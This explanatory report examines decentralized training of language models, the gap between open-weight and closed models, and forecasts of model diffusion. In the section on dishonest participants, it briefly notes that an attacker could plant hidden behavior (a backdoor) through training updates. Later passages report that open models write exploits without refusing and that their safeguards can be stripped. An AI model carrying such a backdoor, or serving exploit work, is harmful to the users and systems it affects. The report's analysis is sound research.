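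Covenant-72B looks much weaker than newer models. Its results were mixed even against LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier, in July 2023, after training it with almost twice as much compute. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) but lower on HellaSwag (80.6% to 84.3%) and Winogrande (75.9% to 80.4%).

The run was open to anyone, but hobbyists could hardly have joined because each participant needed at least eight B200s, among the most powerful chips Nvidia sold. The published settings allow a rough estimate of the cost. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, and together they processed about 200 million tokens in 21 minutes. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens would take 81 days and about 260,000 chip-hours. At the $2.90 per chip-hour that one programmer paid for B200s in September 2026, the run would cost roughly $760,000. Including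 participants whose work the system didn't use would add perhaps 40%.

The system rewarded participants for useful work through a blockchain called Bittensor, so none of them had to cover the whole cost. Unlike EleutherAI, Covenant AI therefore did not depend on a single sponsor.

### Splitting the model among smaller machines

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the entire model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must store the weights, the adjustments and running averages of past adjustments. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs more than a terabyte, while a good gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes.

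Pluralis gave each machine only part of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided the model's 32 layers into seven consecutive stages and had several machines run each stage. A small program sends a piece of text through one machine per stage, then goes back through the same machines to calculate how to adjust the model. If a machine drops out, the program chooses another.

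This arrangement has its own communication problem, since the machines must pass on intermediate results for every piece of text. Pluralis designed the model so that these results fit into a hundredth of the usual space. Machines that run the same stage also develop different weights as they train, so every 20 steps they average 5% of their weights. Training continues during the averaging, and the software applies the result as a correction so that it doesn't erase what the machines have learned in the meantime.

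The run lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026. For the same rated computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a run with a similar model on a normal H100 cluster. Avraham and colleagues say that its training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run. However, they stopped after 60,000 of the 154,900 steps in the training schedule. The schedule was meant to gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to the model, which usually improves it toward the end, so completing it might have made the model noticeably better.

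Pluralis-8B relied much more on consumer hardware than the other networks did. Of the contributors' machines, 55% used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090. But many contributors were probably using workstations or rented servers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a home computer has, and the median download speed was 703 megabits per second.

Pluralis also supplied a large share of the machines. It ran all 24 machines for the first and last stages and another 20 for the five middle stages, where it admitted about 60 outsiders at a time. It trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps. The system could not take everyone who wanted to help, and of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in, usually after waiting several hours.

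### What holds the networks back

People who lend their machines can leave whenever they like. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, but training speed fell sharply only twice. In tests with a smaller model, performance suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. Covenant AI kept spare participants ready. In an average round, 24 submitted work and 17 had it accepted. Turnout was still lower than planned, and the company had to extend its training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

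Dishonest participants are harder to deal with, especially when the network pays for work. Someone could submit random numbers or copy another participant's changes. Covenant AI's system tests a sample of submissions by applying each one to the model and measuring whether the loss falls. It also checks whether a submission helps more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant probably didn't do the assigned training, and the system gives them a negative score. The system limits unusually large changes so that no single participant can dominate the average.

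Pluralis used a central service to confirm that each new machine was running unmodified software and to give it a digital certificate, which the other machines required before working with it. Both networks therefore let strangers contribute but kept some central control over whose work counted. Honest mistakes and lazy copying seem manageable. A patient attacker planting hidden behavior in the model could be harder to stop, because the changes that plant it could also lower the loss.

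Bandwidth is less of a barrier than it was, but the published figures need to be read carefully. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, with each participant limited to uploads of 110 megabits per second and downloads of 500. But one compressed update for a model with 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which would take well over two minutes to upload at that speed, and downloading updates from 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. Either the connections were faster than reported or the limits applied to each chip. Pluralis required 200 megabits per second, and its tests at 50 and 100 produced many failed exchanges.

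Post-training is another weakness. Covenant AI fine-tuned its chat model separately, after the networked run had finished, and left out examples with long reasoning. That model scored 26% on the MATH benchmark, whereas Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96%. The two teams tested their models differently, but not differently enough to explain a 70-point gap.

In principle, reinforcement learning suits a network well because most of the work is attempting problems. A machine can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The company then trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Networks can add reasoning to a good base model, but the best base models still come from companies.

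### How far below the frontier?

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest networked training runs at about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The table's assumed figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is consistent with that estimate. The two models from 2022 are compared with Google's PaLM, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Frontier model | Frontier compute ÷ model's compute |
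|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 5.7 × 10²² | PaLM | 44 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | PaLM | 6.5 |
| Apertus | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 | 80 |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Grok 4 | 450 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4 | 1,050 |

The compute gap has widened for the largest publicly supported runs. BLOOM, trained on France's public supercomputer, came within a factor of seven of PaLM's compute. Three years later, Grok 4 used 80 times as much compute as Apertus, even though Apertus's developers had 16 times as much as BLOOM's. The gap for Covenant-72B is probably larger than the table shows, since companies had almost certainly trained bigger models than Grok 4 by March 2026.

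Networked training had been catching up with frontier training. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest networked runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, networked training would catch up in about five and a half years. But it started from almost nothing, which makes rapid growth much easier, and the two runs from 2026 don't continue the trend. Covenant-72B's compute falls within the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B used half as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Unless someone has trained a much larger model over the internet since then, the gap grew in 2026.

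The networks may also be smaller than Epoch AI suggests. It puts Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. But Covenant-72B's settings imply only 8 × 10¹⁶ with a full 20 participants, or nearly 4,000 times less than the data center. Epoch AI's figure may be a mistake, because its own estimates of how far such networks could grow fit the lower speed.

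Those estimates come from two older networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4's training compute. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The contrast suggests that a network would have to pay its participants, as Bitcoin does, to get near the frontier. Epoch AI doubts that any will get there this decade.

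Large companies can also use these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from companies that spread one run across several of their own data centers, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines such a run across a dozen sites with 10 gigawatts of power. Better ways of training over slow connections would therefore help both volunteers and the largest developers, who, unlike the volunteers, already own the chips.

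## How far do freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones?

The best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as the best closed models did three to ten months earlier, depending on the test and the method of comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest estimate, dated December 3, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Models trained by networks of outsiders, such as Covenant-72B, are much further behind. The strongest open-weight models are closer because rich companies train them and then give them away.

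### Turning scores into days

The rule from the first section measures an open model's lag by counting back to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. For example, in Epoch AI's table of scores from May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind.

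A single release can change the lag a great deal. Before Kimi K2.6, the best open model was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 149.94, just below OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released on August 7, 2025, so open models were 255 days behind on April 19. Kimi K2.6 cut the lag to 153 days the next day. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and it would have reached 191 days by May 28 if none had appeared. An average over all days is therefore higher than an average over release days alone.

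The scores are also uncertain, so the measured lag depends on how closely an open model must match a closed one. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of its benchmark data, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 passed that test against GPT-5.2, which scored 153.72 on December 11, its lag would drop to 130 days or less.

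### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Few models take every test, and some tests are much harder than others, so a simple average of scores would be misleading. Evaluators instead borrow item response theory, a method for scoring exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is:

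pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. Models that took different tests can be compared because the calculation accounts for how hard each test was.

CAISI rates models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

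Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. In its index, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to roughly seven months.

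### The published estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured how long open models took to reach each level of the index. The lag varied widely. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Closed models moved ahead again in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

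Epoch AI's newer figure of four months is an average over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The gap in quality was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. If an open model must score strictly higher than the closed one to count as a match, the lag becomes six months, closer to the seven months implied by the frontier's pace. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the method changed and the interval for the older estimate includes four months.

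Other general estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a range of four to eight months based on other people's data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months:

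5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

AISI, the British institute, also ran its own tests of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks such as finding flaws in programs. The institute also had models attack simulated computer networks, including one attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

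In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The gap in hacking ability had therefore narrowed, but AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The April jump could have widened the gap again, or the results could differ just because Epoch AI used different tests.

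| Source | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | 3.5 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | general, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | 4, or 6 with strict matching |
| A forum study | 2026 | general, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| The same study | 2026 | general, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 |
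| Raschka | December 2026 | general, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Several organizations compared GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, with closed models. The table includes the general index that produced the 3.4-month lag cited in the first section and results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Tester | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
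|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | standard programming benchmarks | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Independent index | general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI | attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |

A developer's own comparison tends to be the most flattering. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad.

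DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by one to five points on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, whose questions are public. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%.

The forum study found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Developers can train on public questions by accident, or keep adjusting a model until it scores highly on a well-known test. The results suggest that developers of open models do this more than developers of closed ones, or benefit more from it.

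Private tests can exaggerate the gap in two ways. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Some developers of closed models have also had access to supposedly private questions. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek's weights on chips it rented and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It still found an eight-month lag, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

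The measured gap depends as much on a test's subject as on its secrecy. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a much larger gap in hacking. Given 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

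Whether a model appears to lag can depend on the test, even when both tests measure hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws.

Tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against judging models from every period on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the concerns of its time. When nearly every model gets almost full marks on an old test, the gap on that test disappears even if the models aren't equally capable.

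### DeepSeek-R1 and the direction of the count

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The forum study measures how long after a closed model passes a given benchmark score, usually a multiple of 5%, an open model does the same. R1 was the first open model to pass several of these scores, each about 4.3 months after a closed model had. The study found that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

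If DeepSeek had kept R1 private, the lag would probably have been longer, perhaps about six months instead of four. In the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025, an update of DeepSeek's V3 passed o1-preview on March 24, 2025, 193 days after o1-preview came out.

R1 did not close the gap on every kind of task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* covers WeirdML, a private set of 19 unusual machine learning problems. R1 was the first strong open reasoning model in that test, but it didn't match OpenAI's. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, neither an updated R1 nor three newer Chinese models had matched it. The lag on WeirdML was therefore at least 11 months, compared with four on most other benchmarks.

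The 130 days are both the age, in January 2025, of the level that open models had just reached and the time that OpenAI's new model stayed ahead, counting from September 2024. Current estimates measure the first, so they leave out every level that no open model has reached yet. Policymakers usually need the second, because they want to know when people will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

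Extending a past trend is risky too. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one popular index that reached zero on December 3, 2026, but doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's best open model was 93 days behind.

All these estimates also leave out closed models that their developers have not released. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low, since leading companies sometimes hold back their best models over safety or commercial concerns, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

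### Downloading a model and running it

Moonshot said it would release Kimi K3's weights by July 27, 2026, 11 days after launching the model. Few people who downloaded the weights could run the model, because with 2.8 trillion parameters, it needs at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips). At $3 per chip-hour, the rate used earlier for eight H100s, 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year running constantly.

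Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policies, separates the date when people can get the weights from the date when they can use them. In that model, a person gains the capability at time

min(T, ℓ)

where ℓ is the delay between the release and effective use, and T is the time that person would need to get something equivalent another way. For a university without a large cluster, ℓ could be long even when the download is free.

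Most people avoid the problem by paying a hosting company to run the model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Customers share the cost of the chips, so each pays very little to use a huge model. But the host can see what they ask and can cut them off, much as OpenAI could with GPT-3. People who want to use a model without supervision have to find their own chips or settle for a smaller model.

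Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters at half a byte each, with some working space left over, but Kimi K3 is 70 times larger than such a model.

Smaller models have improved partly because developers train them on much more text. Epoch AI reports that training text per active parameter in open-weight models has more than tripled each year since 2022. Smaller models still tend to know fewer facts, so they may take longer to match the best closed models on work that depends on broad knowledge. The consumer estimate is more than a year old, and several of the largest open models have come out since.

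For someone planning a cyberattack, the gap may be smaller in practice than in measured ability, because the public versions of closed models have safeguards, some of which CAISI switched off for its measurements. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved writing software to exploit a flaw, and anyone who runs an open model can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, though weaker than the best closed models, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

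### The companies behind the short lag

The open models in these comparisons come from well-funded companies. Tsinghua University researchers founded one of them, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.AI), in 2019, and it paid for the chips used to train GLM-130B in 2022. By July 2026 it was worth $65 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to CAISI. The academics who started Z.ai did get within months of the frontier, but only after it had become one of China's richest AI companies.

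Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about nine times as much as Olmo 3, Ai2's fully open model, and 20 times as much as Covenant-72B. At the prices and efficiency Ai2 reported, V4 Pro's final training run alone would cost about $20 million.

Computing power doesn't fully explain the companies' results either. Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus took slightly more compute to train than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, while Apertus solved almost no contest mathematics problems. The companies also spend heavily on experiments, data and reinforcement learning, and some may have saved time through distillation. But money doesn't guarantee success. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1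 Pro.

These companies can also stop giving their models away. Meta released OPT and Llama 3.1 405B for download, but it offered Muse Spark, which it launched on April 8, 2026, only through its own service. Muse Spark scored 155.11 on Epoch AI's index, a level that closed models had first passed 62 days earlier. The best open model that day, GLM-5.1, was eight months behind the closed models. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap would have been two months.

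## What forecasts of diffusion can these cases support?

Ben Cottier ended his study of GPT-3 with predictions, three of which can now be checked. He was about right on how many developers would reach GPT-3's scale, and right that the leading laboratories would publish less. On the third, later models have cost more to copy but have not taken longer. The cost of the copies over time also supports a simple formula for when a group can afford to train a given model, but modest changes to the inputs move the answer by years.

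### How many developers reached GPT-3's scale?

By August 2022 roughly ten developers had built a model like GPT-3, and Cottier expected about 20 more to do so by August 2024. He calculated that DeepMind's scaling formula cut the compute needed for an equivalent model to a third. Because money is unevenly spread, he guessed that a threefold fall in cost would let ten times as many developers, or 100, afford the model. He lowered this to 20 because most of them would lack the engineers.

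Epoch AI's database uses Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP but includes models outside his definition, which covered only text-predicting models that use all their weights for every token. Its published totals also count models rather than developers.

| Date of count | Models known to exceed 10²³ FLOP | Models that may or probably do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 81 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 |

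The first row comes from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) and the second from *Large-Scale AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2024). The October page gives 198 language models out of 221 "with known compute", but 221 must be the total for both columns.

Perhaps 150 of those language models came out in the two years that Cottier's prediction covers. For 100 new developers to have trained them, nearly all would have had to stop after one model, leaving few for Google, Meta and the other established companies. Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models of this size by March 2024, so 100 new developers was almost certainly too high.

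A hand count gives a minimum of 16 developers. It includes each developer once if Cottier had not already listed it, if it trained a model of the right type from random weights between September 2022 and August 2024, and if the model's published parameter and token counts imply at least 10²³ FLOP. Falcon-40B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, qualifies with 6 × 40 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Models from Bloomberg, MosaicML, Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Kunlun, XVERSE, OrionStar, Stability AI, Silo AI, Reka, LG and the LLM360 project also qualify. Mistral and Inflection almost certainly belong too, but they didn't say how much text they trained on. The list is surely incomplete, so Cottier's figure of 20 was either about right or somewhat low.

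Cottier may have been lucky, though. For a threefold saving to multiply the number of developers by ten, that number must rise with roughly the square of the saving. The corrected scaling formula gives only a 1.6-fold saving, which by the same rule means about 27 more developers before allowing for missing engineers and about five after. Something else must have brought in the rest. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT's success after November 2022, which fits Cottier's finding that publicity did more than anything else to speed up work on GPT-3-like models.

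The newcomers were mostly companies. Rahman and colleagues attribute 71 of the 81 models in the March 2024 count to industry, six to industry and universities together, two to government institutions and two to universities alone. GPT-3's level of compute had spread quickly, but almost entirely among people with investors.

### Did the leading laboratories publish less?

Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more secretive. The developers in all nine of his case studies had published their training process, architecture and settings, according to his summary for Rethink Priorities. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training compute and method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the 2026 document accompanying that model, describes the training data only by type, such as public web pages, material from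 partners, and text from users and human trainers. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Google has not released the weights of its leading Gemini models.

Cottier made a riskier prediction about the reaction to this secrecy. He gave a 70% chance that, for at least five years, some developer would be able to match the best models within a year and would choose to share its own. That has held so far, with one year left. However, he named Meta as a possible example, and Meta has since kept Muse Spark closed, while Chinese companies now share such models instead. Forecasters could apparently predict that some developer would share these models, but not which one.

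### Were later models harder to copy?

Cottier expected future leading models to be at least as difficult to replicate as GPT-3, and measured by cost, they have been. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that spending on hardware for the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. No volunteer or university project in these cases has trained a model with nearly as much compute as the strongest models of its time.

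The prediction failed when measured in months. It took 23 months for a company to offer researchers a model roughly equal to GPT-3. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was better than GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4 came out, and DeepSeek took about four months to release a competitor to o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* now lists more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale. Higher costs shut out small groups but didn't slow the rich companies that wanted to catch up.

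### A formula for when a group can afford a model

Suppose a training run cost C₀ when the original developer did it, and that the cost of getting the same result halves every h months. After t months it is C₀ × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to a group's budget B and solving for t gives:

t = h × log₂(C₀ / B)

For GPT-3, take Cottier's estimate of $12 million for the final run, a budget of $500,000 and the 9.5-month halving time from the GPT-2 copies of 2019 to 2024:

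t = 9.5 × log₂(24) ≈ 44 months

Counting from May 2020, that is January 2024. The first fully open model from a non-profit to match GPT-3 may have been Ai2's OLMo 1.7-7B, which came out in April 2024, after 47 months. It scored 52% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3 when the prompt included worked examples. Training it took about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost roughly $380,000 on A100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, at $2 an hour per chip. For that budget, the formula also gives 47 months.

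This close agreement doesn't mean much, because the halving time comes from prices up to July 2024, which nobody had in 2020. In May 2020, OpenAI reported that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition was halving every 16 months. A forecaster who used that figure would have expected a $500,000 copy of GPT-3 in mid-2026.

The formula's accuracy also depends on which model counts as the first to match GPT-3. In June 2023, two Berkeley researchers released OpenLLaMA-13B, trained on public data with donated chips. It performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA of the same size, which Meta had reported to be better than GPT-3 on most tests. If OpenLLaMA counts, the formula's predicted date was seven months too late. OLMo 1.7-7B could probably recall fewer facts than GPT-3, so a stricter test could have put the date of the first match after OLMo's release.

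OLMo 1.7-7B also shows the weakness of counting developers by training compute, because a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would narrowly exclude it. The first OLMo, released two months earlier, had the same number of parameters and used slightly more training compute, but scored only 28% on MMLU.

The next table gives the date on which each budget would have been enough for a GPT-3 equivalent.

| Halving time | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
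|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | April 2023 | April 2022 | June 2021 |
| 7.7 months | November 2024 | May 2023 | January 2022 |
| 9.5 months | November 2025 | January 2024 | June 2022 |
| 12 months | April 2027 | December 2024 | December 2022 |

Each of the first three halving times fits the copies of GPT-2 over some period, but they give dates 21 months apart for the $500,000 group. The original cost of GPT-3 is also uncertain, and Cottier's 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million moves the January 2024 date to anywhere between January 2023 and March 2025.

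Doubling the budget, or halving the original cost, always brings the date forward by one halving time. An error in the halving time matters more when the gap is large, because it changes the whole wait in proportion. If the $500,000 also has to pay for experiments and failed runs, at Cottier's usual ratio of three to one, the wait grows by 15 months.

### How the formula does on other models

The same 9.5-month halving time gives mixed results for other models. In the table, the actual wait runs from the original's publication to the end of the copy's training, or to the copy's release if the training end date is unknown.

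| Model | Original | Approximate cost | Wait from the formula | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | GPT-3 | $1.7 million | 27 months | 20 months |
| BLOOM | GPT-3 | $3.4 million | 17 months | 25 months |
| OLMo 1.7-7B | GPT-3 | $0.4 million | 47 months | 47 months |
| Covenant-72B | GPT-3 | $0.8 million | 38 months | 70 months |
| Olmo 3.1 | GPT-4 | $2.75 million or more | 37–46 months | 33 months |

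For OPT-175B, the error may come from the starting date. If OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, as Cottier guesses, Meta's copy was ready 27 months later, which is exactly the interval the formula gives.

Covenant-72B arrived almost three years later than we would expect from its cost alone. A network could have paid for such a run in 2023, but the methods for training over the internet weren't ready and no such network had yet tried. Covenant-72B was also much better than GPT-3, so its date is poor evidence of when a network could first have matched GPT-3. BLOOM also arrived later than expected on cost, and it was probably weaker than GPT-3.

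The comparison with GPT-4 rests on one benchmark, MMLU, where Olmo 3.1 got the same score. The formula gives a range because GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million counting only its chips' depreciation, or about $78 million at cloud prices. Ai2 was faster than either figure implies, perhaps because it trained Olmo 3.1 partly on reasoning traces from stronger models, which the formula doesn't account for.

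So the formula is best read as an estimate of when money stops being the obstacle. It can't predict when somebody will decide to build the model, and Meta took 17 of the 23 months to make that decision.

### Why these cases may mislead

Cottier warned that he was generalizing from a small set of models in one narrow field, and that counterexamples could overturn some of his conclusions. He knew of only four deliberate attempts to copy GPT-3: OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B, and two projects that Connor Leahy told him about, neither of which had succeeded. Only one of the four succeeded, and many users doubted that it had.

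Cottier learned of those two failures only because he asked. There are probably others, since a team whose model turns out badly has little reason to publish it. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 would have been recorded as a success if he had not rechecked his scores and published the result. Leaving out failed projects makes copying look faster and more reliable than it is. A project that stops early is still informative. EleutherAI's work shows that an equal copy took volunteers more than 20 months, and a forecaster should record that minimum instead of dropping the project from the average.

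The volunteers also picked targets they had some hope of reaching. OpenAI had described GPT-2 and GPT-3 in detail, and one generous sponsor could have supplied the chips for either. None of these projects tried to copy Google's PaLM, which took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The lag for models that somebody tried to copy is therefore a biased guide to the lag for leading models in general. Cottier made a similar point about DeepMind, which responded to GPT-3 in seven months. He considered that unusually fast for such a large jump in compute and engineering.

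Donated chips also make the timing of replications hard to predict. Leahy, the Brown students and EleutherAI paid little or nothing for their training runs, so their budgets don't explain when they could start. A forecaster would have had to predict that Google would lend TPUs with little vetting, or that a young cloud company would want the publicity. With a sponsor, a copy can appear years earlier than the formula predicts. But sponsors can also run short of chips, as CoreWeave did during the chip shortage.

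Everyone who copied GPT-3 knew that it worked. According to Cottier, this knowledge was the main thing Google and DeepMind had lacked. If a company keeps a new ability secret, its rivals may not start looking for it. Lags measured from publication therefore can't show how long such a secret would last.

### Could AI agents replace the missing engineers?

Expertise was the second-largest obstacle to copying GPT-3, and AI agents might now supply some of that expertise. Models can complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that in 2022 the best model finished half the tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds. By early 2026 the task length had reached 12 hours, and in November METR measured up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

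Cottier's talent model gives a rough idea of how much agents could save. A beginner team might run rented chips at 30% of their maximum speed and use only a fifth of its compute on the final run. Suppose agents raised the speed to 40% and prevented enough mistakes for the final run to use half of the compute. The project would then cost 3.3 times less, which under the formula brings the forecast date forward by a little over 16 months. This is a one-time saving, and the cost would not fall faster afterwards unless the agents kept improving.

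It is doubtful whether agents can do this yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

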